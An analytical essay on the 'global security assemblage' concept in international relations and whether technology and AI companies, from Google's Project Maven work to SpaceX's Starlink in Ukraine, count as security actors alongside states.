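# Security assemblages and AI companies as security actors

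## What a global security assemblage is

A global security assemblage is a setting in which public and private, global and local actors cooperate and compete to produce security and the rules for it. The term comes from international relations. Rita Abrahamsen and Michael C. Williams introduced it in *Security Beyond the State* (2009), an article on commercial security in Sierra Leone and Nigeria, and published a book under the same title in 2011. A security actor in such a setting is any organization that provides security or helps decide what counts as a threat and how to meet it. Police forces, guard companies and the security departments of oil firms all qualify. Technology and AI companies that work for armies and intelligence agencies are newer candidates, and few studies have applied the concept to them. How well it fits them depends on what Abrahamsen and Williams designed it to explain.

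### Is the state losing power?

Since the sociologist Max Weber, scholars have commonly defined the state by its monopoly on the legitimate use of force. Commercial security seems to weaken that monopoly. Abrahamsen and Williams (2008) point out in *Public/Private, Global/Local* that private guards often far outnumber the public police. Much of the early writing on commercial security therefore asked whether companies were gaining power at the state's expense.

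Abrahamsen and Williams reject the assumption that power is a fixed quantity and that a state must lose whatever a company gains. In the book's last chapter, *Security, politics and global assemblages*, they deny that the changes they observed are simply a matter of "more or less state power". They ask instead how new forms of power change the boundaries between public and private and between global and local.

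They argue partly from history that the line between public and private has moved before, and that its place at any moment reflects the interests and power relations of the time. They also argue from empirical evidence that private security can extend a ruler's reach. The ruler of a weak state, for example, can use a mining company and its guards to keep control of the regions that earn money. The political scientist William Reno made the same point in an endorsement on the publisher's page for *Security Beyond the State*, saying that everyday private security strengthens states on the periphery of the world economy while changing the basis of their authority. The zero-sum question also rests on the assumption that domestic and world politics are separate. John Agnew called this the "territorial trap", and Abrahamsen complains in *Securing the City* that her discipline keeps falling into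 it.

The choice of subject also mattered. Most earlier work dealt with mercenaries and private military companies, above all Executive Outcomes, a South African firm that took part in Sierra Leone's civil war. In *Security Sector Fusions and the Remaking of Political Life in the US*, Schehl (2024) retells how the firm offered in 1994 to send its soldiers to stop the genocide in Rwanda, and how Kofi Annan, then a senior UN peacekeeping official, turned it down. In such accounts, the company is an alternative to the state. Ordinary commercial security staff, by contrast, guard gates, answer alarms, move cash and advise on risk, usually with the state's permission and often alongside it. Abrahamsen and Williams insist that the growth of commercial security revives neither the chartered trading companies of the seventeenth century nor the ventures of Cecil Rhodes.

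Private security is also a very large business. By 2008 Group4Securicor, the security company with the widest geographical reach, had 530,000 employees in 115 countries. The two researchers' country report on Nigeria, *The Globalisation of Private Security* (2005), gives estimates of 1,000 to 2,000 companies there, many of them unlicensed, with at least 100,000 employees.

### From disassembly to reassembly

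The book's theoretical chapter, *Power and governance*, defines global security assemblages as "transnational structures and networks" in which actors and norms of different kinds "interact, cooperate and compete". These interactions produce new institutions and practices, and a way of governing security that is not confined to a single territory. The definition includes norms because several, possibly conflicting, norms can apply to the same person. For example, an officer at an oil company's gate may be subject to a police regulation, the company's code on the use of force and an international statement of human rights principles.

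Abrahamsen and Williams explain the origin of such settings using the sociologist Saskia Sassen's three-step account of globalisation. The first step is state disassembly, the partial transfer of state functions to other bodies, often with the state's own participation. In much of Africa, foreign lenders made spending cuts a condition of aid in the 1980s and 1990s, and governments could no longer pay for basic services such as protection. Tello (2011), reviewing the book in *Revisando la securitización de la agenda internacional*, credits it with taking that history into account. Elsewhere, police forces existed but worked mainly to keep rulers in office, so citizens who could afford private protection sought it. Governments contributed to this shift by licensing the security companies and lending them police.

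Private bodies then acquire capacities and legitimacy of their own. The leading Nigerian companies bought armoured vehicles, radio alarms and satellite tracking, and moved from guarding into risk analysis. They formed trade associations, which lobbied for training standards and the expulsion of unlicensed "quacks". International trade law also helped, because the World Trade Organisation's agreement on services covers private security and gives member states a reason to open their markets to foreign firms.

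Reassembly, the last step, joins the transferred functions into new structures that sit inside countries but work across borders. For example, an oil terminal in the Niger Delta is on Nigerian soil, but the money, equipment, staff and standards that protect it come from several countries.

Ranito (2019), in *Global Security Assemblages*, a survey of the concept's first decade, reads Sassen as bringing non-state bodies into governance as "equal and active participants". "Active" is right, but the African cases don't support "equal", and nothing in Sassen's three steps requires it. The steps explain where the parts of an assemblage came from but leave open how much each part matters once they work together.

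### What Bourdieu adds

Abrahamsen and Williams borrow two ideas, field and capital, from the French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu. A field is an area of social life in which actors compete for position under shared rules. Ranito repeats a comparison with a sports field, which has its own game, star players and lore. Capital is any resource that gives an actor influence in a field. Economic capital is money and what it buys. Cultural capital is expertise, such as a consultant's knowledge of how to assess risk. Symbolic capital is recognised legitimacy, and the main example is the state's standing to speak for the public.

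The value of a resource depends on the field. An actor with money can hire guards, but where the law forbids guards to carry guns, it cannot put together an armed patrol with money alone. An analyst who uses these terms has to say which actor holds which resource, what that resource can do in that setting, and which actor gets its way when two want different things.

*Security Beyond the State*, by Abrahamsen and Williams, draws on two years of fieldwork. They report well over 100 formal interviews in London, Washington, Brussels and Madrid, and in South Africa, Nigeria, Sierra Leone, Kenya and Uganda. They also talked to people on patrols, at checkpoints and in bars. The full case studies cover Nigeria, Sierra Leone, Kenya and South Africa. All the major security and resource companies gave them access, although many colleagues had predicted that they would refuse. This access gives a good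 view of how the arrangements run from day to day, but it may favour the companies' account of them.

### State police in Shell's oil areas

Oil companies cannot leave a troubled area as other investors can. Abrahamsen and Williams argue in the chapter *Of oil and diamonds* that companies that want the Niger Delta's oil have to work there and must create conditions that allow the work to continue. This was hard in the early 2000s, when communities that suffered from the pollution and saw little of the revenue attacked pipelines and staff, armed gangs stole crude oil on a huge scale, and the fighting killed about 1,000 people a year. Nigerian law also barred private security companies from carrying firearms, so armed protection had to come from the state.

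*The Globalisation of Private Security* describes the security forces Shell used in Nigeria. The company had 1,200 supernumerary or "Spy" police, whom the Nigerian Police Force recruited and trained at the oil companies' request. They were unarmed, did mostly guard duty and included an intelligence unit. Shell paid and directed them. It also used about 600 armed officers, some from the regular police and some from the Mobile Police, a paramilitary force nicknamed "Kill and Go". Another 700 soldiers and sailors were stationed at its sites. In total, about 2,500 people from state forces worked for Shell.

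Command over the armed police was divided. A senior company security official held operational authority, and the officers had instructions to follow the company's guidelines on force, but they still took orders from their own commanders. The 2011 book reproduces a set of these guidelines for policemen on special duty in Shell's areas. Oil companies also paid military commanders an administrative fee and soldiers a stipend. They fed and housed the soldiers, and often supplied and maintained their vehicles and boats. By 2009, Shell's support for Nigerian government forces had reached an estimated $65 million, according to *Dirty Work*, a briefing by the London campaign group Platform.

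Guard companies rented police on similar terms. A firm that wanted Mobile Police applied to the Inspector General. By various estimates, it then paid 120,000 naira for permission, monthly fees to two commanders and 2,000 naira per officer for each twelve-hour shift, all without receipts. Eight shifts by one officer cost more than an average private guard in Lagos earned in a month. These payments did not make the officers obey the company. "The police do not take orders from anyone", one commander told the researchers. A company's influence over the officers it paid for depended on joint training, shared procedures and personal relations.

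Chevron's patrol boats show how finely the parties could divide authority. Outsourcing Services Limited, Group4Securicor's Nigerian partner, ran the boats with its own crews, mostly former navy men, and each boat also carried a navy contingent. The company's mariner was in charge until a "life threatening situation" arose, when authority passed to the senior officer of the government forces. Nobody had defined exactly what counted as such a situation, so the most important decision on board was judging when one had begun.

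The 2005 report describes the "privatisation of public policing" and predates the concept of the assemblage. The book reanalyses the Delta case in Bourdieu's terms, which fit it well. Shell and Chevron had economic capital, which bought guards, boats and a say in daily operations. Outsourcing Services Limited had cultural capital in the form of expertise. Some observers and oil industry sources said this expertise had made the government forces more disciplined, though they were hardly neutral. The Nigerian state had the symbolic capital of public authority and the legal right to use arms. Its officers could fall back on both in an emergency and overrule the company, which prevailed in routine operations.

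None of this gives a useful answer to the zero-sum question. The Nigerian state gave up daily control of many of its police, but the arrangement protected the oil revenue it depended on, along with Shell's installations, and commanders earned fees. The losses fell on people who belonged to neither side. Abrahamsen and Williams call Nigerian society "over-policed and under-secured", because officers who guarded paying clients gave other people little protection and often extorted money from them at roadblocks. Delta communities made little or no distinction between the oil companies and the forces that protected them.

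In cities, the client can be a district. Group4Securicor provided security for the Central City Improvement District in central Cape Town in partnership with the public police, and Abrahamsen and Williams also trace the company's material, cultural and symbolic capital there. Protection again depended more on wealth than on risk. Tello notes in her account of the book that residents of wealthy areas are more likely to see themselves as potential victims of urban crime and can pay for protection, although residents of poor areas are more likely to become victims.

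### Does the concept explain anything?

A sceptic could object that the word "assemblage" adds nothing to the Nigerian case. Almost any combination of ministries, companies, police units and codes of conduct involves interaction, cooperation and competition, so the label can be applied to all of them without explaining any. Abrahamsen and Williams concede part of the point. According to Ranito, they regard the term as more descriptive than theoretical, and they see this as an advantage because it keeps researchers close to what people do.

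Ranito's survey shows that within ten years scholars had applied the concept to Somali security markets, Lebanese politics, the Czech guard industry, Stockholm's main airport, the London Olympics and the households of private contractors. Collier adapted it to cyber security, with a different account of how such assemblages form. This range may mean that the concept is widely useful or, as a sceptic could argue, that it excludes nothing. Ranito values it because it draws attention to everyday dealings between public and private forces. But she thinks researchers have stretched it to its limits in places between war and peace, where foreign interventions, rebels, traffickers and terrorists all shape security. Some of these actors gain from disorder, while the concept, as she reads it, assumes that the parties are working towards stability.

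That last criticism is only partly right. The 2009 definition mentions competition and doesn't require a common aim. The Nigerian report also discusses oil thieves and the widespread suspicion that politicians and members of the security forces were behind them. But the cases in the book centre on firms that wanted order around their property, and the concept that grew out of such cases has rarely been applied to parties who want disorder.

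Bourdieu's concepts of field and capital offer the best reply to the criticism that the assemblage approach only describes, and the reply works up to a point. Applied to the Nigerian case, they give an explanation that could be proved false: Shell depended on the Mobile Police because the law denied guns to private guards. If so, letting private guards carry guns should have weakened the police commanders' position, a prediction the concept of an assemblage would not have produced alone. The Nigerian guard industry apparently shared this view, since at least two of its associations were lobbying for the right to carry arms.

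Bourdieu's explanation of who prevails is circular unless someone has identified the relevant resources beforehand, because an analyst can always credit the winner with more capital after the event. His field theory also fits poorly with assemblage theory. A field has shared rules and some kind of boundary, whereas an assemblage includes actors who follow different rules and has no obvious boundary. Abrahamsen and Williams admit to "slippages" between the two theories, and Ranito doubts that a field can extend to a global scale at all. Bourdieu is therefore most useful for explaining who prevails inside an assemblage whose members are already known, and much less useful for determining where the assemblage ends.

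Schehl, drawing on Eve Tuck's critique of assemblage theory, argues that Abrahamsen and Williams struggle to find room for political values and identities. The criticism is persuasive because capital indicates what a police commander or a company is able to refuse, but is a much weaker guide to what either would think it wrong to do.

Tello's objection is political. She thinks the book presents privatisation as a fait accompli and ends by justifying it, partly by arguing that well-run companies restrain abusive police. She also calls its division between military and commercial security artificial. She has a good case on this second point, because the book's Sierra Leonean material includes Lifeguard, a guard company that grew out of the private military company Executive Outcomes. Still, the book makes the division deliberately, so extending the assemblage concept from guarding gates and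 pipelines to war requires a justification.

The concept would exclude more cases if its users applied Sassen's and Bourdieu's criteria together. An arrangement would then qualify only if a state function had passed at least partly into private hands, the arrangement worked across borders, and the private party had a resource that gave it a say in how security is done. A foreign factory that sells boots to an army would not qualify because, although it does business across a border, it has taken over no state function and has no influence on whom the army protects.

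## The case for counting technology and AI companies as part of security assemblages

An AI company that works for an army is harder to classify than a factory that makes the army's boots. Its software may determine which vehicle in a drone video an analyst looks at first, and its contract terms may forbid some of the things the army wants to do. The company also needs the government's money and sometimes its help against foreign spies. The case for treating such companies as members of a security assemblage starts from this mutual dependence. On this view, technology and AI companies produce security together with governments and help them decide what counts as a threat. This distinguishes them from mere suppliers, which have no say in how their customers provide security, and from rivals, which try to take the customers' place.

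One difficulty is the test that a state function must have passed into private hands, because no government ran a web browser or a large language model and then handed it to a company. Cyber security raised the same problem earlier.

### Companies first, governments later

Collier (2018), in *Cyber Security Assemblages*, keeps the concept but rejects Sassen's account of how such settings form. Her sequence begins with a state that gives up part of what it does. Collier finds no such beginning in cyber security, where most of the tasks were new and appeared only as people came to depend on networks. Governments were outsourcing other military and security work at the time, but here they were taking on functions they had never had. He replaces her three steps with five overlapping shifts:

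1. Universities, governments and companies develop the underlying technologies. ARPANET, a forerunner of the internet, connected its first host computer in 1969.
2. The private sector grows. After ARPANET closed in 1990, companies such as IBM, Microsoft and Apple expanded around the world and acquired political roles. Microsoft, for example, created a diplomacy team to lobby in international forums.
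3. States realise what is at stake. Britain budgeted £1.9 billion for cyber security for 2016 to 2021, and the Pentagon requested $34.7 billion for 2017 to 2021.
4. Mixed arrangements multiply, and so do disputes. Companies and agencies share information about threats, while governments challenge practices that companies had already settled, such as strong encryption.
5. New actors and processes emerge through "generativity", Jonathan Zittrain's term for the capacity of digital technology to serve purposes its makers did not foresee. The US National Security Agency (NSA) wrote hacking tools, a group called the Shadow Brokers leaked them, and North Korea used them in the WannaCry ransomware.

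In cyber security, companies had established the working norms before most governments took an interest, so officials had to justify having a role at all, whereas Nigerian guard companies had to win recognition in a field where the police already had it. Collier notes that officials often do so by analogy with the past, comparing access to encrypted phones with the wiretaps of earlier decades. The state's symbolic capital is therefore one of the things that governments and companies contest.

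His British examples show that companies and the state can cooperate and conflict at the same time. The Chinese company Huawei supplied communications equipment for critical infrastructure. It also paid for a centre where staff from GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, took that equipment apart to look for security risks. Apple publicly opposed the British government over encryption, while GCHQ told the company about flaws in its products.

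Saying that companies came first is a simplification, since soldiers and academics were there before the market was. Collier's claim concerns who dealt with security problems after the networks became commercial, and he does not count some military and intelligence agencies as latecomers. His fifth shift is also less a stage than a change that can happen at any time. But he does establish that a company can become a security actor without taking over anything from a state. The test of a transferred function therefore has to include new tasks of public protection. Many software firms will then pass it, because nearly all of them repair flaws in their products. This makes it much more important to test whether a company has a real say in how security is done.

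### Which sequence does AI follow?

Collier wrote before large language models reached the public, so extending his argument to their developers is an inference, though a good one for the making of AI systems. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) describes how Silicon Valley pushed ahead with AI and cyber security, mostly for shopping, games and food delivery, while distrust between the technology industry and the Pentagon grew. By the early 2000s, some people on both sides wanted to repair the relationship. Governments now buy AI that companies developed largely for other customers.

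The use of AI in war looks more like Sassen's sequence. Military analysts already watched drone footage, and when software picks out the objects in it, part of that state task moves into a system that a company may have built. Small Wars Journal's *Epistemic Delegation* (2026) uses its title term to describe governments' dependence on private systems to generate and interpret the knowledge behind military decisions. The article does not claim that companies replace commanders, so its account is close to Sassen's partial transfer.

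Hardly any research from 2025 and 2026 applies the assemblage concept directly to AI developers, and most uses related concepts instead. *The AI Security Bubble* (2026), a conference paper on competition between the United States and China, uses the idea of a "military-tech-industrial complex". The Loop's *How AI is becoming a core instrument of state power* describes structural integration without formal nationalisation. Hoijtink and van der Kist (2025), in *Platforms on the Frontline*, trace the spread of the platform model in defence technology. These works support the view that companies and states are becoming more closely integrated, but none of them tests the assemblage concept. The most detailed evidence comes from research on Google, which also relies mainly on other concepts.

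### Google's security work

A. A. van Hardeveld's doctoral thesis at the University of Amsterdam, *Google's expansion into security* (2025), examines how Google used its digital dominance to gain a position in security. One chapter, which first appeared as Planqué-van Hardeveld's *Securing the Platform* (2023), draws on more than 160 company documents to identify 32 security products and projects from 2014 to 2018. Thirteen were cyber security and privacy tools, such as Gmail's spam filters. Eight concerned transparency and relations with governments, and eleven dealt with harmful content.

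The second group is good evidence that Google helped to define threats, though these often came from governments. The company warned users about suspected state-sponsored attacks and treated overly broad official requests for data as a danger. On harmful content, regulators put pressure on the company. In March 2018, the European Commission said that internet companies should be ready to remove extremist material within an hour of notice. Google relied heavily on software to find videos to remove. Between July and September 2018, YouTube removed about 7.8 million videos, of which an automated system had flagged 6.4 million. Regulators named a kind of harm, and Google used its software and staff to determine which videos fell under it.

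Planqué-van Hardeveld reached the figure of 32 by deliberately counting whatever Google itself presented as security. The list includes the company's fight against the right to be forgotten, which lets people have some search results about themselves removed. The figure is therefore a better measure of how widely Google used the language of security than of how much protection anyone received.

In the introduction to the thesis, van Hardeveld quotes Abrahamsen and Williams's definition of an assemblage to support the point that private involvement does not necessarily erode the state. But van Hardeveld explains the findings mainly by platformization, the reorganisation of an activity around a company's platform, which centralises data and spreads applications outward. Platformization explains how Google's designs shape what other people do, but it is less suited to explaining what those people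 can refuse.

Web certificates are the hardest case to explain as partnership. Browsers use these certificates to check that a website is genuine, and browser makers negotiate the requirements with certificate issuers in an industry body, the Certification Authority Browser Forum. Van Hardeveld studied the forum's email lists and interviewed eight practitioners and experts. The browser makers, Google prominent among them, pressed for automation. Governments had to follow the browser makers' rules if they wanted their online services to open in Chrome or Safari. For the Dutch government, this would have meant investing in automating its digital infrastructure. It chose instead to stop supplying the certificates directly, and Dutch providers now depend on commercial vendors.

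This is state disassembly in Sassen's sense, because the government gave up something it used to do. Browser makers' rules had much the same effect here as lenders' conditions had in Africa. The parties negotiated in a common forum, but the Dutch government could only comply or leave, so the case is a poor example of producing security together.

Van Hardeveld concludes that Google's conduct towards governments depends on the setting. The company keeps its distance when cooperation could damage its standing as a neutral platform. It treats governments like any other user where its services have become infrastructure, and it sides with them when it can earn money over the long term, as in its defence work.

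### Project Maven

The Pentagon set up Project Maven in April 2017 to detect and track objects in drone footage with machine learning. *Machine Learning and the Platformization of the Military* (Hoijtink and Planqué-van Hardeveld 2022) describes the project's early problems. Some Reaper drone footage had position data burned into the image, which interfered with the algorithms. Staff in Tampa had to move files by hand between separate systems for sorting, labelling and development. Early detections were right only about half the time. The software also failed to recognise women in full-length burkas in Afghanistan because it had not been trained on images of them.

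Google's machine-learning platform TensorFlow provides labelled data, ready-made components and trained models, so users do not have to build everything from scratch. Programmers outside the company contribute code, but Google's developers keep considerable control over what enters the main version. The military could bring its data together on such a platform and let many units develop and retrain their own applications. Nobody outside the project knows exactly what Google did for the military. Its engineers may have done little more than explain the software, or they may have used drone video to develop algorithms.

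| Party | Contributed | Wanted | Could block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon | Footage, money and the military task | Faster analysis and a model for wider use of AI | Release of official records and, with Google, publicity |
| Google's managers | TensorFlow and expertise | Larger contracts without harm to the company's image | Joint publicity and the company's further participation |
| Protesting employees | Skilled labour for the company | An end to the contract and to future military work | Secrecy, through leaks, and some engineering work |
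| Open-source contributors | Code, data and models for TensorFlow | A good shared tool, with no common position on Maven | Almost nothing once their work was public |

Google said the first contract was worth $9 million, but according to Hoijtink and Planqué-van Hardeveld, internal emails showed that the managers expected the work to grow to as much as $250 million and connected it with a much larger cloud contract. The managers also controlled what the public heard. According to an email published by The Intercept (2018), Google worked through another contractor, ECS Federal, on terms that ruled out press releases without mutual consent. The Pentagon had stronger means of secrecy, and when The Intercept (2019) asked for records about Maven, officials withheld all of them under a law on critical infrastructure and argued that disclosure could lead to deaths.

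Employees broke this control by leaking. About 4,000 signed a petition against the project, and a dozen resigned. BNN Bloomberg (2018) reported that engineers had also refused to build a tool that Google needed for military contracts. In June 2018, the company announced that it would not renew its Maven contract and published principles that ruled out AI for weapons but allowed other military work. The withdrawal was incomplete. In an email that The Intercept (2019) obtained, a senior Google executive repeated the promise not to renew but seemed to hedge on ending all ties with the project. A Google venture fund had also backed Labelbox, a data-labelling start-up that won an Air Force contract in 2020.

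Maven continued after the employees stopped their company from renewing its contract. The military later built shared platforms that resembled TensorFlow, and all US military commands now use the Maven Smart System, according to The Wire China. This outcome fits an assemblage better than a simple contract between buyer and seller, because employees who were not parties to the contract changed what the seller did. A list of contractors would also leave out the researchers and programmers in many countries who had improved the software Maven used.

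The open-source contributors are nevertheless hard to count as members of the assemblage, because many of them did not know the military was using their work. They supplied part of the product but had no say in how it protected or endangered anyone. Google's managers and employees meet the test of real influence and so count as security actors in Maven, but the open-source contributors do not.

### Military work since 2024

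AI companies have dropped many of their limits on military work. OpenAI removed its explicit ban on "military and warfare" uses in January 2024. Meta opened its Llama models to US defence agencies and their contractors that November. Google deleted its promise not to develop AI for weapons in February 2025.

In June 2025, the Pentagon gave OpenAI a contract worth up to $200 million, and in July it offered contracts with the same maximum to Google, Anthropic and Elon Musk's company xAI. By then, the ceiling on data-analysis company Palantir's contract for the Maven Smart System had risen to about $1.3 billion. OpenAI announced on 28 February 2026 that its models would run on the Pentagon's classified networks, according to *OpenAI-DoW Deal*, a briefing by the British think tank BISI. Chatham House (2026) finds that commercial AI firms are increasingly embedded in defence and national security,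 and that many countries are trying to build their own AI capabilities.

The contracts prove only that the companies are suppliers. Usage policies are better evidence that they belong to security assemblages, because a company that can restrict what an army does with its model influences how security is produced. These policies resemble Shell's guidelines on force for the police officers it paid. The companies' decisions to relax their policies can support either side of the argument. They may show that developers have come to share the government's view of the dangers, or that disagreeing would lose them too much government money. Employees have also lost influence. About fifty lost their jobs after sit-in protests in 2024 against Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion cloud contract that Google and Amazon signed with the Israeli government in 2021.

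Some evidence from Washington supports the claim that companies help to define threats. The Brennan Center, a New York policy institute, reports that industry leaders have gained a larger role in policy on buying, testing and overseeing the technologies they sell. Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, has argued that the West has lost its ability to deter China and blames regulation and bureaucracy. He thus identifies China as an enemy and recommends faster purchases from companies like his own. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has likewise called weapons buying "unacceptably slow" and ordered an overhaul. Their agreement does not establish who persuaded whom, and arms makers warned of foreign threats long before AI.

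As in the Niger Delta, some of the people who bear the risks belong to neither party. Privacy International's *What does it mean when Big Tech goes to war?* accuses AI firms whose products are used worldwide of treating their non-American users as acceptable collateral. These users cannot vote in the United States or take part in negotiations over its military contracts.

### Access to models that find software flaws

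Cyber defence provides better evidence of joint production than most military contracts do. In April 2026, Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations, but not the general public, access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is very good at finding software flaws. The partners included Amazon Web Services, Microsoft, Cisco and JPMorganChase, whose systems many other people depend on. They could use the model to search for weaknesses and repair them before attackers had equally capable tools.

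Ten years earlier, it was GCHQ that told Apple about flaws. With Glasswing, a private developer supplied the means of finding them and chose who received it first, and so whose systems could be repaired first. Few decisions bring an AI company closer to the definition of a security actor. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* notes that AI labs set such conditions of access ad hoc and differently for different parties, while governments try to regain oversight. This resembles Collier's fourth shift, in that companies' habits are already in place when officials start to object. *Dawn of the national security tier of AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, speculates that the most capable AI will end up in de facto partnerships with the US government. Glasswing is limited evidence for this, since a company can share a model with banks and software makers without acting for the state.

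The developers also need protection themselves, because a foreign government that stole a leading model would gain its capabilities. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) estimates that private investment could protect a lab against highly sophisticated attackers within two to three years, but that protection against states with billion-dollar budgets would take at least five years and require active support from national security agencies. These agencies could, for instance, test a lab's defences by attacking them with methods that outsiders find hard to reproduce.

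*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) takes the idea further and proposes a partnership between the United States, its allies and private companies. The partnership's computing clusters would be on US soil, and the US national security community would run their physical, cyber and personnel security. According to the proposal, this would probably slow research and make it harder to recruit and keep staff. Some of the measures might count as discrimination if a company introduced them without a government mandate. The developers would then need the state's legal authority as well as its expertise, much as Shell needed armed police.

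## The case that owning infrastructure gives companies power of their own

When Ukraine's army came to depend on a single American satellite network in 2022, Ukraine could not switch suppliers the way a mining company unhappy with its guards can hire another firm. Some scholars therefore think that words such as "hybrid" understate what has changed. They stress infrastructural power, the influence that comes from owning systems others depend on, such as clouds, satellites or browsers. The Dutch government could comply with Google's browser rules or leave, but a government at war may be unable to leave.

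### Autonomous companies or shared power?

In *Digital corporate autonomy*, Broeders, Sukumar and colleagues (2025) argue for a strong version of this view, that technology companies act autonomously in world politics. They object to theories that treat companies as instruments of their home states. In one such theory, "weaponised interdependence", Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman argue that a state with authority over the hub of a network can spy on the other users or cut them off. Broeders and colleagues reply that the hub also gives power to the company that owns it, perhaps more than it gives the state. They add that much diplomacy has become informal, so executives settle matters directly with ministers.

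On this account, a company is autonomous if it is strong enough to choose between complying with states' demands, working around them and defying them, even if it is not free from all constraint. This makes the claim hard to refute, because both compliance and defiance count as uses of autonomy. Cases are informative when a company and a powerful state wanted different things, but much of the evidence from Ukraine is not of this kind. Intel and AMD, for example, stopped selling even consumer chips to Russia, which went further than sanctions required but in the direction Western governments favoured.

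Liebetrau and Jacobsen (2025) make the moderate version of the case in *Infrastructuring public-private relations*, arguing that infrastructures mediate the relations between states and companies. For example, the location of a server or the reach of a satellite signal affects what each party can do and what others hold it responsible for. In the University of Copenhagen's *Digital infrastructure reshapes the logic of war* (2025), Liebetrau says that researchers should stop asking whether states are losing power to Big Tech and instead study how the two share it. Abrahamsen and Williams rejected the zero-sum question for similar reasons. The moderate version is therefore easy to combine with the assemblage concept, while the strong version is a rival to it.

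### What the companies did for Ukraine

| Service | Who asked | Who paid | Who could withdraw it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon and Microsoft moved government data abroad | Ukraine and the companies, in direct talks | Largely the companies | The companies, within the law of the countries involved |
| Microsoft warned of Russian cyberattacks | Microsoft made the first approach | Microsoft, which gained data in return | Microsoft |
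| SpaceX provided Starlink | Ukraine's digital minister, on Twitter | SpaceX, then also the United States, Poland, Germany and others | SpaceX |
| SpaceX provided Starshield, its version for governments | US agencies, in talks with SpaceX | SpaceX and US agencies | SpaceX and, according to Reuters's sources, the White House |

In *Building the digital front line*, a report for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, Schroeder (2025) asked executives why their companies had helped Ukraine. Nearly all stressed that the war had a clear right and wrong side. Many companies also had staff and customers in Ukraine, and some hoped for contracts, a better reputation or the chance to test products in combat. Difficulty coordinating aid and fear of Russian retaliation discouraged them. In the early months, most acted without a request from an allied state or payment from Ukraine.

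These findings partly support the strong version, since the companies did not wait for instructions. But executives have an obvious reason to emphasize the moral motive. Companies on both sides of the Atlantic also told Schroeder that they could not continue forever without government help, so they had less freedom to continue than to start.

The transfer of Ukraine's data shows how many parties one such service can involve. Before the invasion, the Ukrainian government relied on servers in major government buildings in Kyiv, where a missile strike could have paralysed it. It could not legally use cloud services until parliament changed the law in February 2022. As Broeders and colleagues recount, an Amazon executive met the Ukrainian ambassador in London on the day of the invasion, and they worked out which data mattered most. Amazon then helped carry millions of gigabytes out of the country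 on portable storage devices. Microsoft moved the data of ministries, the military, schools and hospitals to data centres across Europe free of charge, a service worth $540 million.

Ukraine thus gave up some control over its data to protect the data from missiles. Liebetrau points out that servers in NATO countries also benefited from the alliance's power to deter an attack. Broeders and colleagues note that a host country such as Poland could become a target as a result. The companies had the technology, but Ukraine's parliament had to permit the move, and other states' territory made it safer. This fits the moderate version of the argument better than the strong one. Amazon and Microsoft could have used their position as leverage, but the restrictions on Ukraine that Broeders and colleagues describe all concern Starlink.

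Microsoft's knowledge of cyberattacks gave it a different kind of influence. Early in the war, it warned the Ukrainian government about FoxBlade, malware that threatened government systems, and worked with a White House cyber official to stop its spread. It then opened a 24-hour encrypted channel to the Ukrainian authorities. Intelligence services and EU institutions cite its reports on Russian attacks, and Liebetrau concludes that the company helps to "define what the threat is", which is half of the definition of a security actor.

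But Microsoft was not the only source of such knowledge. Schroeder mentions that the security firms Mandiant and CrowdStrike had been active in Ukraine since at least 2014, and US Cyber Command sent teams to look for Russian intruders. A government that distrusts one company's report can compare it with others, even if no other firm sees exactly the same networks. Threat reports therefore give Microsoft influence over what officials believe, but much less power to stop them from acting.

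### Starlink near Crimea and Kherson

Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's digital minister, asked Elon Musk, the head of SpaceX, for Starlink terminals in a tweet on 26 February 2022. Musk replied within twelve hours that the service was active. SpaceX had been preparing to enter Ukraine for several weeks and was waiting for official approval. Its president, Gwynne Shotwell, later said the tweet was the government's permission.

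Musk had disabled Starlink coverage within 100 kilometres of the Crimean coast before Ukrainian drone boats set out to attack the Russian fleet, and he refused when the Ukrainians asked him to activate it, according to a Washington Post correction quoted by The Daily Wire. He said that agreeing would have made SpaceX "explicitly complicit in a major act of war", according to ABC17 News. The Post had published an extract from Walter Isaacson's 2023 biography of Musk, which gave the best-known version of the story, that Musk had secretly told engineers to turn off the coverage and so stopped the attack. Musk denied this, and Isaacson withdrew the claim.

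Musk therefore refused a request to extend the service rather than cutting off an attack in progress. It is less certain whether the coast had ever had coverage, since Musk says that SpaceX never activated it and the Post reports that he had disabled it. Isaacson relied on Musk's account of when the policy began, as his posts, reproduced in Fortune (2023), show. The University of Copenhagen's summary of Liebetrau and Jacobsen's study still repeats the original story.

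Reuters later reported a real shutdown elsewhere. Its investigation, carried by the Daily Asian Age as *Musk shuts down Starlink service as Ukraine reclaimed territory* (2025), cites three people familiar with an order Musk gave around 30 September 2022 to cut service during a Ukrainian counteroffensive. According to the report, staff deactivated at least a hundred terminals in areas including Kherson. Surveillance drones lost their connection, artillery units struggled to aim, and Ukrainian troops failed to encircle a Russian position at Beryslav, although they later retook the town. SpaceX called the report inaccurate but did not identify any errors.

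Kherson is much better evidence for the strong version than Crimea. In Crimea the company declined to extend a service, as any supplier can, but in Kherson it cut off a service that soldiers were using in battle. The three sources believed that Musk feared Russian nuclear retaliation. Some senior US officials shared this fear, but Reuters could not establish whether any of them had spoken to him after the shutdown. Ukrainian officials who called the Pentagon in a panic still learned very little about the cause.

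SpaceX also had leverage over Washington. In autumn 2022, it asked the Pentagon to take over paying for Ukraine's service. A senior defence official recalled that the department "started to get a little panicked" because Musk could turn Starlink off at any moment. According to Broeders and colleagues, the Pentagon agreed to pay $145 million. SpaceX's request leaked, and Musk appeared to withdraw it after a public backlash. The company eventually agreed to share the costs with US agencies and to provide more capacity through Starshield.

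*Private infrastructure in geopolitical conflicts* (Abels, 2024) attributes SpaceX's conduct to both profit and politics. In this account, the company saw the war as a chance to win capital and contracts, mostly from the United States, but also tried to appease other states it depended on, above all China. If Abels is right, SpaceX made its own decisions but was far from independent, because it needed some governments' contracts and others' goodwill. Its interests could also coincide with Ukraine's. In January 2026, Ukrainian officials confirmed that they were working with SpaceX to disable Starlink on Russian drones (*What Iran's Starlink Shutdown and Ukraine's Drone War Reveal*, 2026).

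### Who limited Starshield in October 2026?

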